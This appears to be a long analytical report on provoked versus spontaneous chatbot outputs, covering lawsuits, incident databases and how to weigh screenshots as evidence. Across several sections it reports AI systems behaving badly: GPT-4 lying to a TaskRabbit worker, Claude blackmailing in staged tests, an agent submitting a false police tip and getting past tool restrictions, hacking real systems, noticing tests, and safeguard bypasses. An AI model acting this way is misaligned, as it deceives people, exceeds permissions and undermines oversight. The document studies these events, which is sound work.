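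This argument's weak point is the word "foreseeable". With a billion users, almost any behavior is foreseeable, so it could make a company liable for everything. Courts don't expect cars to protect someone who drives off a cliff on purpose. A workable standard would weigh how serious the harm is against how difficult the trick is. By that standard, a safeguard that fails after 300 automated attempts on an unreleased model may be a decent one, unlike the one that failed when a tester typed "This is for a presentation!"

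The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because one party's blame doesn't reduce the other's. A burglar who robs a bank is fully guilty even if the manager left the vault open, and the manager is still negligent.

### A prank, a victim and a vulnerable user

In a harmless prank, the fact that the user provoked the output settles nearly every question about the incident. Bakke got his screenshot, the dealer kept its Tahoe, and the main harm was some embarrassment. Futurism notes that the offer wasn't binding, which fits the ordinary rule that a buyer can't hold a seller to an offer the buyer knows isn't serious. The company may want to fix the chatbot, but it owes the prankster nothing.

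A company should have to honor a false promise its chatbot makes to a sincere customer, but not the same promise made to a prankster. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay about C$800 to a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

When a user targets a third person, for example by asking Grok to undress a woman in a photo, both arguments apply in full. The user deserves at least a ban, but the woman can't protect herself by using the product sensibly. Only the company can stop the next request, so the user's guilt doesn't excuse the company.

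Terms of service are a poor answer to a stranger in a photograph, who may never have agreed to them. They are an agreement between the company and its users, so breaking them gives the company a reason to close a user's account. KQED reports on a lawsuit in which four plaintiffs are suing xAI over deepfakes and the company's terms have become an issue. Goldman, a legal expert quoted in the article, says courts are inconsistent about when updated terms bind users, and that the answer often depends on the design of the screen.

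The hardest case is a vulnerable person who gets around a safeguard. The authorship argument assumes that the person who provokes the chatbot is not the person who gets hurt, but here they are the same. A suicidal teenager who claims to be writing a story does intend to get a forbidden answer. That intention is part of the emergency the safeguard exists for, so treating the teenager as an attacker would be like blaming a psychiatric patient for climbing over a railing that was too low.

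No safeguard stops every user, though. If a chatbot refuses repeatedly, gives a crisis line each time and yields only to an elaborate deception, its maker may have done everything anyone could reasonably ask. It matters how easily the safeguard gave way and whether the chatbot itself told the user how to get around it. Both points are in dispute in *Raine v. OpenAI*.

### Foreseeable misuse in European law

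The EU's AI Act gives the second argument a legal form. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behavior or interaction with other systems. The definition doesn't mention the user's motive, so it covers predictable attacks as well as predictable mistakes.

The Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants or grading exams, to assess and reduce the risks of such misuse. A general chatbot usually isn't high-risk, so this requirement doesn't directly cover what Grok posts or how ChatGPT answers a teenager. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, including adversarial testing. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to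 16 months.

The Act also gives injured people little basis for suing. In a case about AI Overviews, LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, observed that the Act provides only for a complaint to the regulator, in addition to existing remedies. The EU's new Product Liability Directive should be more useful to claimants. It covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, and requires courts to consider reasonably foreseeable use. Its preamble extends this to misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, including the predictable behavior of children.

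### A journalist who didn't believe the answer

*Walters v. OpenAI* concerns a false statement that nobody had tried to provoke. Frederick Riehl, a journalist for AmmoLand.com, used ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the summary falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the suit as apparently the first of its kind over a chatbot.

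Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the main steps of the reasoning:

- Defamation requires a statement that a reasonable reader would take as fact.
- A reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have done so without checking. The complaint was newer than ChatGPT's training data, ChatGPT had repeatedly warned of mistakes, and Riehl knew from experience that it produced "flat-out fictional responses".
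- Riehl did not in fact believe the summary, so it conveyed no defamatory meaning.
- Walters also had no evidence of what precautions a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have taken, so he couldn't show negligence.

OpenAI had stressed that Riehl did not believe ChatGPT's output. One heading in OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reads "Riehl Immediately Verifies That ChatGPT Had Made a Mistake". Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) also attributes the result to the disclaimers and to Riehl's admission.

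The ruling helps companies most when users provoked the output. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into calling a politician a thief doesn't believe the answer either, and if they post it as true, they are the one spreading the lie. The ruling applies much less clearly to a user who believes a false accusation and fires an employee over it. The negligence finding depended on missing evidence, so a plaintiff who supplies it could do better. The decision also came from a state trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

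Google did worse in the Munich case, decided on May 28, 2026. Two related publishing companies complained that searches for their business with the German word for "scam" produced AI overviews linking them to subscription traps and fake phone orders. They argued that the AI had confused them with unrelated firms. Such a search looks like a leading question, but Google didn't dispute that its own autocomplete had suggested it.

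Google argued that it only displayed other people's information, and that the text no longer appeared after the system had revised it. The court still granted most of the preliminary injunction, which is not a final judgment. It treated the overviews as Google's own content, so Google was directly liable and couldn't use the legal protections for search engines and hosts. The overviews were labeled as AI-generated, but the label didn't protect Google the way ChatGPT's disclaimers had helped OpenAI in Georgia.

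### Simple prompts and song lyrics

The clearest judicial statement about provoked outputs comes from *GEMA v. OpenAI*, which the same Munich court decided on November 11, 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued over the lyrics of nine songs. According to SpaceDaily, OpenAI argued that users produce the chatbot's output and are responsible for it.

The court disagreed because of how GEMA obtained the lyrics. Its prompts were questions like "What are the lyrics of [title]?", sometimes with a request for the chorus or first verse. The prompts included nothing about the lyrics' content. OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed and trained the models, so it controlled the copying, and a person who merely triggers a copy by typing a question isn't the one who made it. The court also rejected comparisons with selling platforms and with online recorders that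 copy whatever a user selects, since OpenAI's models had determined the content.

The court added that control could pass to the user if the user provokes the output. In BananaIP's English version of the published summary, control "can be lost" this way, which is firmer than the judgment's "could". The court didn't have to decide the point because nobody had provoked these outputs, so it didn't say how much prompting counts as provocation.

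Even a successful provocation defense would have covered only half the case, because the court also held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics, even if they were hard to extract. The news publishers in New York make a similar argument in suing over training as well as answers. *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, an entry in a tracker of AI cases, lists the decision as pending at Munich's higher regional court.

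A newer case came closer to the boundary. GEMA sued Suno, whose software generates songs, over six hits. This time GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in the original lyrics, the title and a style such as "Latino Pop", though nothing about melody or harmony. They also repeated themselves, as the judgment by LG München I (2026) records:

| Song | Identical prompts |
|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 |
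| "Big in Japan" | 124 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 |
| "Forever Young" | 12 |
| "Rasputin" | 8 |
| "Mambo No. 5" | 4 |

Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so GEMA may have had about 350 versions of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" to choose from. GEMA admitted picking the most striking version of each song but denied having provoked the copying. It argued that the other versions infringed too and that ordinary users often paste in original lyrics.

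On July 31, 2026, the court ordered Suno to stop and found it liable for damages. The order covers the songs Suno generated as well as the copies in its model, so 176 attempts did not shift responsibility to the user. That makes sense if users are the authors only of what they supply, since GEMA supplied the words and the tune came from Suno. But getting "Mambo No. 5" after four prompts is much stronger evidence that ordinary customers get copies than getting "Atemlos durch die Nacht" after 176.

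### The misuse defense in *Raine*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that ChatGPT helped him plan his death, and makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. According to a summary of the case by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the parents reject any suggestion of "jailbreaking" and call the death the "predictable result of deliberate design choices".

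In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI listed misuse, unauthorized use and unforeseeable use among the possible causes. The company noted that its terms forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to get around its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* and by Carrier Management.

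Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a full defense to a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. More ordinary carelessness by a user can reduce the damages but doesn't defeat the claim.

By that test, OpenAI's terms may hurt its defense. A rule against evading safeguards is good evidence that the company expected people to try. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI also publicly admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT itself told Adam it could discuss the subject for writing or world-building, and that he then used this excuse. If a jury believes that, it will be very hard to call the evasion extraordinary.

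OpenAI's best evidence is the 100 referrals. They show that a safeguard existed and often worked, which counts against the claim that the company didn't care. But they also show that ChatGPT had over 100 signs that this user was in danger, so a jury could count them for or against OpenAI.

No jury has heard these claims yet. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Raine's case and Allan Brooks's, the recruiter whom ChatGPT misled for three weeks. By December 1 there were 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI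 Over Deaths* (2026) that day described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

A misuse defense would be awkward in that newest case. Charbel Habib alleges that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son, Mathias, to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. He counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions. These are only allegations, but discussing Greek philosophy doesn't evade a chatbot's safeguards.

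Eight state attorneys general, from Arizona to West Virginia, also announced separate but coordinated suits on October 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Many of their claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta.

A federal judge has refused to halt a wrongful-death suit that overlaps with one of the California cases. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, Judge Seeborg reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. If other courts agree, a company's safety tests and conversation logs could become the most important evidence against it, because they record which kinds of misuse it had already seen.

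## Estimating how much of the public record was provoked

Courts and companies can look at conversation logs, but most people judge chatbots from the public record of posts, news stories and incident databases. If most of the bad outputs in that record were provoked, the record would be a poor guide to what ordinary users see. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many were.

### How a reply gets into the record

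A bad reply usually enters the record in four steps, and most candidates drop out at each one.

| Step | What gets through easily | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| A user posts it | Shocking or funny replies, and ones the user set out to get | Private troubles, confidential work, errors the user never noticed |
| Other people spread it | Short, quotable replies | Replies that need a long conversation to make sense |
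| A reporter writes about it | New, emotional stories with a person at the center | Dull errors and technical faults |
| Someone files it in a database | Specific events with a victim | Wrong answers that nobody acted on |

The first step probably favors provoked outputs more than the later steps do, because people who provoke a chatbot often do it to have something to post. Suppose users provoke 1,000 bad replies in a month and encounter 50,000 spontaneous ones. If they post one in ten of the provoked replies and one in 1,000 of the spontaneous ones, the public sees 100 provoked replies and 50 spontaneous ones. Two-thirds of the public record would then be provoked, even though about 98% of all the bad replies were spontaneous.

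The later steps favor visible harm. A death makes the news, while bad advice about a divorce settlement may never come to light, even if someone loses a house because of it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes in *Adding structure to AI Harm* that tangible harm is easier to detect than harm with no material effect. Early contributors to the AI Incident Database also relied on Google, looking for relevant links in the top three pages of search results.

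### What the databases let in

The AI Incident Database is a public collection that human editors maintain. By 2024 it held over 750 incidents backed by more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Its current rules are in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). An incident is an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. Editors ask five questions:

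1. Is there a specific event?
2. Is an AI system identifiable?
3. Did the system help cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

Editors normally leave out model errors that occur only in testing, demonstrations of security flaws that hurt nobody, and general criticism of a product. They usually class a wrong answer that no one relied on as an "issue", the database's term for a hazard that hasn't yet caused harm. These rules should keep out many harmless pranks, but they also keep out many spontaneous errors.

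None of the main fields records how anyone obtained the output. Editors enter a title, a date, a description, the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. The deployer field comes closest, because editors can enter a user or an attacker who used the system on purpose. But they can also enter the company that runs the chatbot, so the field can't separate provoked outputs from the rest. Atherton and McGregor also distinguish misuse, failure and security incidents, but only as an aid to analysis. McGregor knew about the problem, having written the 2023 post that traced Bing's strange replies to Kevin Roose's questions. Some descriptions mention manipulation, such as the one about the $1 Chevrolet, so a patient reader could recover part of the information.

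The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says the service processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, which caused harm, hazards, which plausibly could, and unrelated stories. The page gives two figures for how many events remain each day after this sorting, about 10 and about 30.

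When an event enters the monitor, a model writes the entry's summary and labels from three articles. Articles can join the entry for up to four days, and later ones are likely to become separate events. This is a serious weakness for judging provocation, because the explanation often comes late. For example, Google's account of the fake and real AI Overviews came more than a week after the screenshots began to spread.

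The OECD's labels record details such as the industry, the people affected and the type of harm, but not how anyone obtained the output. Counting entries is also unreliable, because one entry can cover several incidents. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* combines publishers' lost traffic with scammers planting fake phone numbers. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry for a study of nearly 700 cases.

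A third collection is AIAAIC, which stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". Controversies are a broader category than harms, so a prank that only embarrasses a company fits more easily in this collection.

### A study that discarded provoked outputs without counting them

The study behind that single OECD entry, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), comes closest to a count. Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected X posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 about AI systems that had deceived or disobeyed their users. Each post had to include an image or a link to a shared chat.

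| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after a quick screening by a model | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

Under the scoring instructions, a post scored 0 if the user had deliberately engineered the behavior, unless the AI had gone beyond what the prompt asked for. Findings from laboratory tests normally scored 5 at most, and the researchers left them out of the final total.

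The study tried to remove provoked outputs but didn't publish how many it removed. Fewer than 1 in 200 of the screened posts scored 5 or more, but the rest can't all be counted as provoked, because jokes, advertisements, ordinary errors and posts with no transcript also got low scores. The model that scored the posts had to record whether the behavior came from an experiment, but not whether the user had provoked it. It also wrote a few sentences explaining each score, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues could probably estimate how many outputs were provoked from records they already have.

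The filter can miss provoked incidents. The researchers call shared links impossible to fake, but a genuine link could still show a conversation shaped by hidden custom instructions. Their highest-scoring incident, and the only one to get an 8, was an agent's attack on the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh. They lean toward thinking the agent acted without malicious prompting, but Shambaugh couldn't rule out that a person was behind the attack.

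Counting posts also overstates the number of incidents when one event draws a lot of attention. Of the study's 895 posts, 112 were about one event, in which an agent deleted a user's emails. The AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of the incidents the study found.

Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7. The study can't support the claim by Common Dreams, a news site, that chatbots were "scheming" nearly five times as often as in October, because nobody knows how many conversations there were in total. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that more people had begun using agents, and that reporting habits may have changed.

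METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, keeps a smaller list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. The list excludes cases in which users got the bad behavior they wanted, so it can't be used to estimate how common those cases are.

### How to make the count

A small team could produce a usable estimate in a few months:

1. Draw a random sample of, say, 400 incidents in which a chatbot wrote something harmful. The sample should consist of incidents, not news reports, or the most famous cases will dominate.
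2. Write the coding rules before reading the cases. Each incident is fabricated, a planned test, provoked, led, spontaneous or impossible to tell. A company's claim that users were attacking its chatbot isn't enough without messages to support it.
3. Have two people code every incident separately.
4. Measure how well they agree, then settle the disagreements and publish both the original codes and the final ones.

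The rules for classifying incidents need to cover deliberate misuse, which the AI Incident Database includes. A scammer who uses an AI tool to make a fake video gets what the tool was built to make, which is different from tricking a chatbot into misbehaving. Counting such scams as provoked could change the estimate a great deal, so they should have their own category.

The percentage of incidents on which two coders agree is misleading because they will sometimes agree by chance. Suppose they sort 200 incidents into provoked and not provoked. The first calls 100 provoked and the second calls 80 provoked. They agree that 70 were provoked and 90 were not, which is 80% agreement. If they had guessed while keeping the same proportions, they would have agreed on average 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum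 possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

For comparison, two experts who scored 52 posts for *Scheming in the wild* reached 0.70 on a version of this measure that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. But they rated the strength of the evidence for scheming, which may be easier or harder than judging what a user was trying to do.

Incidents that nobody can classify will add more uncertainty to the estimate than sampling error. In a sample of 400 incidents, an estimate that 40% were provoked would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way. But if 120 were provoked, 160 were not and 120 could not be classified, the provoked share could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Many news stories don't include the full transcript, so a range that wide is quite likely.

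### Tests reported as events

Some well-known incidents of AI misbehavior happened only because testers arranged them. In March 2023, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 described how the model got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. Testers at the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, had prompted the hiring as part of an exercise, though nobody had told the model to lie. People retold the incident without the testers, as a chatbot hiring a human and lying to him.

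Anthropic's blackmail experiments became even better known. In 2025 its researchers put Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company, where it read emails that suggested it would be shut down and others that revealed an executive's affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair. The Jerusalem Post reports rates of blackmail and other misconduct as high as 96%, and notes that the company and the executive were fictional. The rate measures Claude's behavior in scenarios designed to leave it few other options. When Anthropic published the experiments, it said it had seen no such case in real use. A reader who saw only the Gulf News headline *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* could easily assume that a real person had been threatened.

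The AI Incident Database doesn't count a failure that stays inside a test as an incident. The OECD's monitor also accepts hazards, so it can include a news story about a test if its model classifies the behavior as one that could plausibly lead to harm. Anyone who quotes the monitor's total as the number of harmful events may therefore be counting some tests.

Staged tests can also miss misbehavior. Willison quotes Anthropic's safety report on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in October 2025. Anthropic did not publish full results for similar extreme scenarios because the model often remarked that it was being tested, and the company didn't trust its behavior there to match real situations. The same model misbehaved on a real website nine months later.

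### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of an automated exercise. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. Claude filled in the form, claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

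Anthropic had told its Claude model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. That omission was careless, but nobody had asked the model for a false tip or steered it toward one, so the tip was spontaneous.

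No journalist discovered the false tip either. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after it was submitted. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The police called the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

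Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, groups such behavior into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token
- using link shorteners to get around limits on the tool that fetches web pages

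Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and didn't name the organizations, partly at their request. Outsiders can't check the impact without the names, though the police statement confirms the main facts of the Philadelphia case. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring.

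The false tip is a problem for anyone who treats "it was a test" as equivalent to "it was provoked". A count that excludes all tests, as the one in *Scheming in the wild* did, would exclude both the staged blackmail and the false tip. The AI Incident Database's editors could reasonably include the tip, because it left the test and reached a real police website. A spam filter unrelated to Claude then stopped it, which fits their definition of a near miss fairly well.

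Even a company with all the logs can overlook an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which Claude was told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet and it broke into real systems. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. Staff found a fourth, from January 2026, only in August, when they were gathering material to share with METR and realized the scan had missed some transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents as serious.

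Companies that search hard for misbehavior and publish the results raise their own totals in the public record, while companies that never look don't add to theirs.

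## Weighing a provoked output as evidence of risk

People use a bad reply from a chatbot to support three different claims:

- The chatbot can produce this kind of reply.
- It does so under a particular kind of pressure.
- It does so to ordinary users.

One genuine output is enough to show that a chatbot can produce harmful content, as long as the chatbot supplied the harmful part. Tay's copied tweets don't meet this condition. Proving that a chatbot can't do something is much harder. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests can't rule out any given harmful capability or behavior.

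The second claim needs a description of the pressure, because "under pressure" can mean anything from one leading question to a month of automated attacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several factors that can significantly change what a red team (a group hired to attack a system) finds, including who is on the team, its instructions and the number of rounds. The claim also needs repeated attempts and, as a control, the same conversation without the pressure.

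In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) show why the control matters. Many experiments give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish its work no matter what and to shut itself down. When the model wavers, the result sounds like self-preservation. Summerfield and colleagues suggest checking whether the model wavers just as much when the conflict is about which of two desserts to recommend.

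Evidence for the third claim has to come from logs or replays of ordinary conversations, because the everyday rate also depends on how often people put the chatbot under that pressure.

### What one screenshot is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favors one explanation over another. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favors neither.

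Suppose a screenshot is genuine, and the fault behind it is either common (1 in 1,000 attempts) or rare (1 in 1,000,000). The ratio depends on how many attempts lie behind the screenshot:

| The screenshot is | Chance of having one if the fault is common | Chance if it is rare | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first attempt | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1,000 to 1 for common |
| The best of 10,000 attempts | over 99.9% | 1% | about 100 to 1 for common |
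| The public's pick of 10 million attempts | almost 100% | over 99.9% | 1 to 1 |

A reader can reach a conclusion by multiplying the likelihood ratio by the odds they assigned before seeing the screenshot. If they thought a rare fault was 100 times as likely as a common one, a screenshot from the first attempt makes the common fault ten times as likely as the rare one. A screenshot chosen as the best of 10,000 attempts makes the two about equally likely. One picked from all the public's attempts leaves the odds at 100 to 1 in favor of the rare fault.

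The second row assumes that the tester reveals only that at least one attempt succeeded. If the tester reports that exactly one did, the evidence instead favors the rare fault by about 22 to 1, because a common fault would have produced about ten bad replies in 10,000 attempts.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) finds the same reversal in tests of ordinary size. Exactly one harmful answer to 520 prompts is nearly seven times as likely from a model with a 0.5% failure rate as from one with a 1% rate, because the model with the higher rate would fail about five times on average.

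The essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* illustrates the principle with a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, though nobody knows which side. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker chose those three flips in advance, the report favors a heads-biased coin by 8 to 1. If the speaker mentions every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the report favors a tails-biased coin by 16 to 1. The essay also warns against dismissing every unwelcome fact because somebody selected it.

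More screenshots of misbehavior don't necessarily show that it is common. Slate Star Codex's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015) opens with a long list of news stories about cardiologists who committed fraud, harassment and worse, then says that cardiologists are probably no less ethical than any other profession. If one in a thousand people in a group of a billion misbehaves, that is a million people, enough to fill the news with examples for years. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* makes the same point about news in general, where the stories are usually true but give a false picture of what is typical.

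The strength of the evidence depends on the method as well as the number of attempts. In Kaur's invented example, a method works 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one, so a success favors "unsafe" by 9 to 1. If the method also works 85% of the time on the safe model, a success is almost no evidence that the model is unsafe. The same is true of getting a chatbot to write a villain's speech, which safe and unsafe models will both usually do.

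### When rarity doesn't reassure

A low failure rate is an average over attempts, and it is little comfort in three situations.

Once an attacker finds a wording that succeeds half the time, anyone who copies it gets the same success rate, however low the average across all wordings is.

One success may also do severe harm, for example by giving someone instructions for the dangerous substances that Jones and colleagues asked about. Kaur shows how to account for that severity. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as a needless delay. The regulator should then want evidence of 100 to 1 for safety before allowing the release. Clean answers to 915 prompts favor a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by that ratio. Favoring 0.005% over 0.01% by the same ratio takes about 92,000 clean answers.

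A chatbot can have a low rate of harmful replies per message and still give them repeatedly to a few vulnerable people. If one reply in 100,000 is harmful, but all the harmful ones go to one user in 10,000, and everyone uses the chatbot equally, then one in ten replies to those users is harmful.

### When provocation does lower the risk

A provoked output is less worrying when the only person exposed to it is the one who asked for it. A man who spends an evening getting a chatbot to insult him learns that it can write insults, but nobody else has to read them. The exception is when the request itself is a sign of danger, such as one from a suicidal teenager.

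In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison draws a related distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection, a term he coined. In jailbreaking, users trick a model directly, often into producing something embarrassing. In prompt injection, the model's context mixes trusted instructions with untrusted text, such as a web page that contains hidden commands. Both kinds of output are provoked, but the victim of prompt injection may be a user who only asked for a summary of the page. So it helps to ask who could be hurt and whether that person provoked the output.

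### Overrated anecdotes or early warnings

Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, think that researchers make too much of elicited outputs. They compare research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals of its own, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between the chimpanzee Nim and its trainers, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs.

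A GPT-4 model deceived a TaskRabbit worker, but critics complain that the researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing. The prompts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell what hints the model received.

Jones and colleagues treat elicited outputs as early warnings that let developers fix rare failures before the public encounters them. Williams and colleagues prefer to replay ordinary conversations when forecasting everyday failures, but they still call traditional tests crucial for catching rare ones.

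Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can reveal worst cases, but they compare a single anecdote to a tennis player's one wrong call that a serve was out. The call could be cheating or a mistake, and only a pattern of calls can show which. They also reject the argument that catastrophic stakes justify accepting weaker evidence, because people who adjust their reading of the evidence to the stakes are prone to groupthink.

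Kaur's calculation resolves the last disagreement. It changes how much evidence of safety a regulator should demand but not the likelihood ratio, so someone can call a test result weak evidence and still want to delay a release because of it. On the other points, the skeptics are right that elicited outputs are weak evidence of what ordinary users will see, but as their opponents argue, this hardly matters when the danger comes from a few determined people.

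The US government faced this problem in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an order on June 12 barred foreign nationals from using the company's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic had to disable them for everyone. The order gave no details, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that used the technique to find a few minor, already known software flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass.

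The technique came from a report by Amazon researchers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* adds that in one case the technique also produced an exploit, a way to take advantage of a flaw, which is more worrying than a list of known flaws. Access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

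The Amazon report supported the second claim, that Fable 5 misbehaves under a particular kind of pressure. The dispute was about how much harm this could do. If other models do the same without a trick, the technique gave attackers almost nothing new, but that comparison comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that a new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. A script could get past a filter that fails at random once in 100 tries by retrying, so much depends on Anthropic's further claim that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

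### Three reports judged

All three of these reports are invented.

A woman asks a reply bot when a museum opens. The bot gives the hours and calls her an embarrassment to her parents, and a screenshot of the reply spreads widely. The reply is still on the bot's account, and her question is the only other post in the thread.

The bot posts 300,000 replies a day, or 9 million a month. If 1 in 1,000 replies contained an insult like this, there would be 9,000 a month, and if 1 in 1,000,000 did, there would be nine. Either way, somebody would have one to post, so the screenshot doesn't help determine which rate is right.

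A search finds two more such insults that month, for a total of three. If 1% of insulted users post about it, there were about 300 insults, or 1 in 30,000 replies. If 10% do, the rate is 1 in 300,000, and if 0.1% do, it is 1 in 3,000.

The bot almost certainly wrote the insult, and probably nobody provoked it, though the bot may have read the woman's older posts. The bot does insult ordinary users, but rarely, and the harm is mild. The estimated rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The next step is to check the dates of the three insults. If they all came on one day, the middle estimate for that day rises to 1 in 1,000, which would suggest a botched update. Reading 3,000 of that day's replies to neutral questions would test this.

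A reporter tells a companion chatbot that she sleeps badly and thinks her husband is hiding something. After 90 messages, the chatbot advises her to move out secretly and stop talking to her sister. She objects that she trusts her sister, and it repeats the advice. She publishes the full transcript and discloses that three similar chats went well.

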